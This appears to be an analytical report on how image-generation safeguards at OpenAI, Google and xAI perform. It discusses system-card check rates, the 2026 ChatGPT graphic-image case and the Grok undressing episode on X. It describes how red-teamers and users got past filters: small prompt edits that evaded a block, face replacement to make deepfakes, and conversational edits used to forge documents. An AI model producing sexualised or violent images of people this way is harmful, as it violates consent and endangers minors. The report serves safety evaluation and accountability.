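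"Image-based requests" appear only in the "Other" category, along with religious figures, compromising pictures of real people and attempts to get around the safeguards. The 1.64% for this category therefore can't be used as a failure rate for editing one picture, let alone combining several.

OpenAI's earlier card, published in April for Images 2.0, has no such result either. The September card for Images 2.5 adds a safeguard that the April card doesn't list, the combined analysis of input pictures and prompts. This is the listed safeguard most relevant to composition, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of results with and without it.

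### How much the prompt check contributes

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports results for the prompt check and the image check separately. An automated grader judged each image ten times and used the consensus to decide whether it broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of the prohibited images each check would have caught, both in a standard mode and in a thinking mode, where the system reasons and uses tools before it generates an image.

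| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Thinking mode produced fewer prohibited pictures than standard mode, which OpenAI attributes to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. However, the checks caught a smaller share of the prohibited pictures that thinking mode did produce. As a result, prohibited pictures that the checks missed made up a similar share of all generated pictures in both modes, at 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

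The earlier invented example assumed that the two checks fail independently, and this was roughly true on this test. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 prohibited pictures that the image check missed (69%), somewhat below its overall rate of 77.2%. In thinking mode, it caught 49 of 107 (46%), close to its overall rate of 47.8%.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of what could happen if spreading a request over pictures or turns made the prompt check useless. If the image check worked as well as before and the model produced the same prohibited pictures, the system would still catch some of them, but the number it missed would roughly triple in standard mode, from 27 to 87 (2.8% of all pictures generated), and nearly double in thinking mode, from 58 to 107 (1.5%).

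This isn't a worst case, because a different route could also weaken the image check, as the hateful stories did, or change how often the model produces prohibited pictures. The stories are particularly relevant to thinking mode because it can make several pictures from one prompt, while OpenAI describes its output check as examining the finished picture. OpenAI gives no result for harm spread across a series of pictures.

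Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of prompts in the September test, compared with 0.9% of pictures in the April results, so the two sets of results don't form a trend. In the September test, neither new model, Sunburst (1.09%) or Flare (1.41%), differed from Images 2.0 by a statistically significant amount.

OpenAI has improved the features that lack separate safety results. Android Authority reported that Images 2.5 follows instructions more reliably over a series of edits without degrading the picture. Results for earlier versions could therefore understate the risk. OpenAI (2025) named image-to-image transformation as a source of new risks when it launched image generation in GPT-4o.

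### Quality scores without safety scores at Google and xAI

Google tests its image models on multiple input pictures and multi-turn conversations, but it publishes the results only as measures of quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers the model known as Nano Banana Pro. People compared pictures from different models side by side, and Google converted their preferences into Elo ratings. Nano Banana Pro scored 1186 on multi-turn work, against 1045 for the original Nano Banana, and 1109 against 993 with one to three input pictures. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that people would prefer the newer model's result in about 69% and 66% of comparisons.

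UniSAFE and EditSafetyBench both tested the original Nano Banana as their Google image model, which was noticeably worse at combining and revising pictures than its successors. The newer model's higher scores don't show that it is less safe, but they are a reason to repeat the tests.

Google's two later cards follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers Nano Banana 2, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) covers a cheaper version and includes a quality test that uses up to 14 product pictures. All three cards list filtered training data, further training for safety, and filters in the finished product. Google also describes red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model break its rules, and evaluations by staff outside the development team. Google gives no attack success rate or refusal rate for any kind of image request.

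The card for Nano Banana 2 refers readers to its base model's card for more safety details. The safety comparisons in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cover text and image inputs, but only text outputs. UniSAFE's gap between text and image tasks suggests that good results for written answers are a poor substitute for tests of generated images. Google describes broad red teaming, so it may well have run such tests internally, but outsiders can't use unpublished results to compare products.

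Nano Banana 2.1, which Google released on October 7, can use up to 14 reference pictures at once, according to Sabah's *Google, görsel üretimde yeni bir çerçeve sunan "Nano Banana 2.1" modelini duyurdu* (2026). The article also reported that Google would retire the previous model on October 29. Citing Google's model card, Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1* reported sharper text, more consistent characters and remaining errors in placing objects.

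xAI, which some reports now call SpaceXAI, appears not to have published a comparable safety card for its Grok image models. Its latest model, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, accepts up to five reference pictures, as reported in The Next Web's *Grok’s image tools get a professional upgrade*. Without a card, outsiders have no official account of whether xAI checks those pictures together.

### The ChatGPT case of June 2026

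In June 2026, the BBC and Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported that ChatGPT had produced graphic pictures in response to a harmless-looking prompt. Some showed severe injuries or a person tied up, and others included nudity or sexual posing. Several combined violence with sexual content. The people in them were AI-generated adults, according to *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT*, IBTimes UK's article on the BBC's findings.

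Mindgard told OpenAI about the prompt in May and at first received an automated message. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but say minor changes got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (B2B News, 2026) reported the test on June 19.

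The case involved a text prompt and no input picture, so it belongs with text-to-image generation, even though the prompt was worded like an editing request. OpenAI told reporters that part of the problem was that such prompts referred to an attached picture when the user hadn't attached one. ChatGPT generated something anyway, and OpenAI said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing file instead, The Indian Express reported. The case provides no evidence that several pictures or turns make ChatGPT easier to misuse.

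The prompt gave an input check little to detect, and the output check let at least some of the pictures through. A company therefore can't assume that its output check will catch everything its input check misses, even for the kinds of harm that are easiest to see.

The news reports give examples but no failure rate. Someone who tries often enough could produce such examples even at the low failure rates in OpenAI's own tests. At the 1.64% rate for Images 2.0, 50 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of producing at least one unsafe picture. But repeated attempts with similar prompts aren't independent, and a prompt that exploits a specific fault could succeed much more often than the average.

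OpenAI and Mindgard still disagreed about whether the problem was fixed. Mindgard's researchers said that further small changes to the prompt continued to produce material of concern. Earlier Mindgard research had also suggested that users could get ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes of real people by replacing faces. OpenAI said it had addressed that separate problem, but the researchers said another method still worked and reportedly supplied a newly generated example.

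The claim about real people may be more relevant to multi-image composition, because replacing a face can involve one picture of the person and another of the scene. But a user could also change the face in a single picture or work through several edits. The coverage doesn't establish which method the researchers used, so the claim doesn't confirm that safeguards failed against any particular one. Mindgard also reported in July that it could get prohibited pictures from Grok, although Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tested the claim (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

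### The altered photographs on Grok

The Grok episode was much larger and involved photographs of real people from the start. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok's account alter photographs of women and children to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, sampled 20,000 pictures that the account generated between December 25 and January 1 and found that about half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

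The sample doesn't separate altered photographs from pictures that Grok made from text alone, and minimal clothing doesn't by itself show a lack of consent. TechSpot reported a broader estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of about 3 million revealing pictures, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X changed its response over about two weeks:

- On January 3, it placed the responsibility on users, warning that illegal prompts could lead to suspended accounts and legal consequences. It apologised for nothing and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).
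- The following week, it restricted image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. One woman whose photographs users had altered told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so she considered the restriction ineffective.
- On January 14, it said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block covered all users of X, including subscribers.

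According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X's January 14 change blocked users in every country from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but blocked newly generated pictures of this kind only where they are illegal. Molla reported in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* that, despite the subscriber restriction, she could still edit a generated picture without a subscription.

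AI Forensics reported in an update that the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14. The group took this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. The subscriber restriction and the public criticism may also have changed who used the tool and what they asked for, so the drop doesn't measure how many harmful requests the safeguards blocked.

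Grok's own website and app remained more permissive than X. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that users could make far more explicit pictures there, and on January 19 it was still finding pictures of people it suspected were minors. Test results from one website may therefore not apply to another that uses the same brand of AI, so evaluators have to record where they made each request.

X's statements describe image editing and don't suggest that users needed two photographs or a series of messages. The episode is strong evidence that a product with weak safeguards can cause large-scale harm through a simple method, but not that composition or multi-turn editing weakens safeguards. It also isn't a typical case of compositional harm because, although the photograph may have been harmless, an instruction to undress the person in it would be a reason to refuse for almost any picture.

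Regulators acted while X was still changing its rules. On January 8, the European Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok, and authorities in India, Malaysia and France opened inquiries, Fortune reported. The Commission later began investigating X over the image generator. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's Privacy Commissioner found violations of consent in sexualised deepfakes made with Grok.

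The EU has also adopted a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery that applies from December 2, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Its effect on general image editors would depend on its scope. A ban limited to tools built to make such images would have little effect on ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, but if it also covered products without adequate safeguards, the gaps in composition and multi-turn testing could become a legal problem as well as a technical one.

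### Testing sequences of edits and newer versions

In the incident most clearly linked to conversation, people forged identity documents by altering pictures of them through conversational edits, according to Chinese press reports from April 2026 cited by Wu and colleagues. Their review covers public evidence up to October 1, 2026, and includes no new tests. They warn that incident reports can't measure how common misuse is. The case therefore shows that people have used conversational edits for forgery, but not that conversations get past safeguards more often than single prompts.

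In their review, Wu and colleagues explain that conversation would be useful to a forger because, if a first attempt at a fake document has a conspicuous flaw, the user can correct it while keeping the rest of the picture. Whether this works depends on how stable the picture remains from one edit to the next and how the refusal filters respond over the whole sequence. They therefore recommend that security evaluations test sequences of edits instead of relying on isolated prompts.

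This argument supports recording at every turn both whether the model refused and whether the document is still readable. A test that records only refusals could count a conversation as dangerous even though the document became unreadable at the third edit.

Someone can use reference pictures to place the same person or document template in several invented scenes. The resulting pictures will be consistent with one another because they share a source, and a newsroom or insurer might take that consistency as confirmation that the scenes are real.

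OpenAI adds C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made, and an invisible SynthID watermark to pictures from Images 2.5, however many images or turns the user needed to make them. Both can help someone identify a generated picture after it leaves the product. But Wu and colleagues point out that saving the file in another format or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata, and that a valid record of origin doesn't show whether the event in the picture happened.

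Such tests also need repeating when the product changes, because older safety scores may not carry over to newer models. According to EURweb, the security company White Circle found in October 2026 that attacks designed to produce nudity succeeded 20.7% of the time against Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% against Nano Banana 2, and 7.8% of the time against GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3% against GPT-Image-2.
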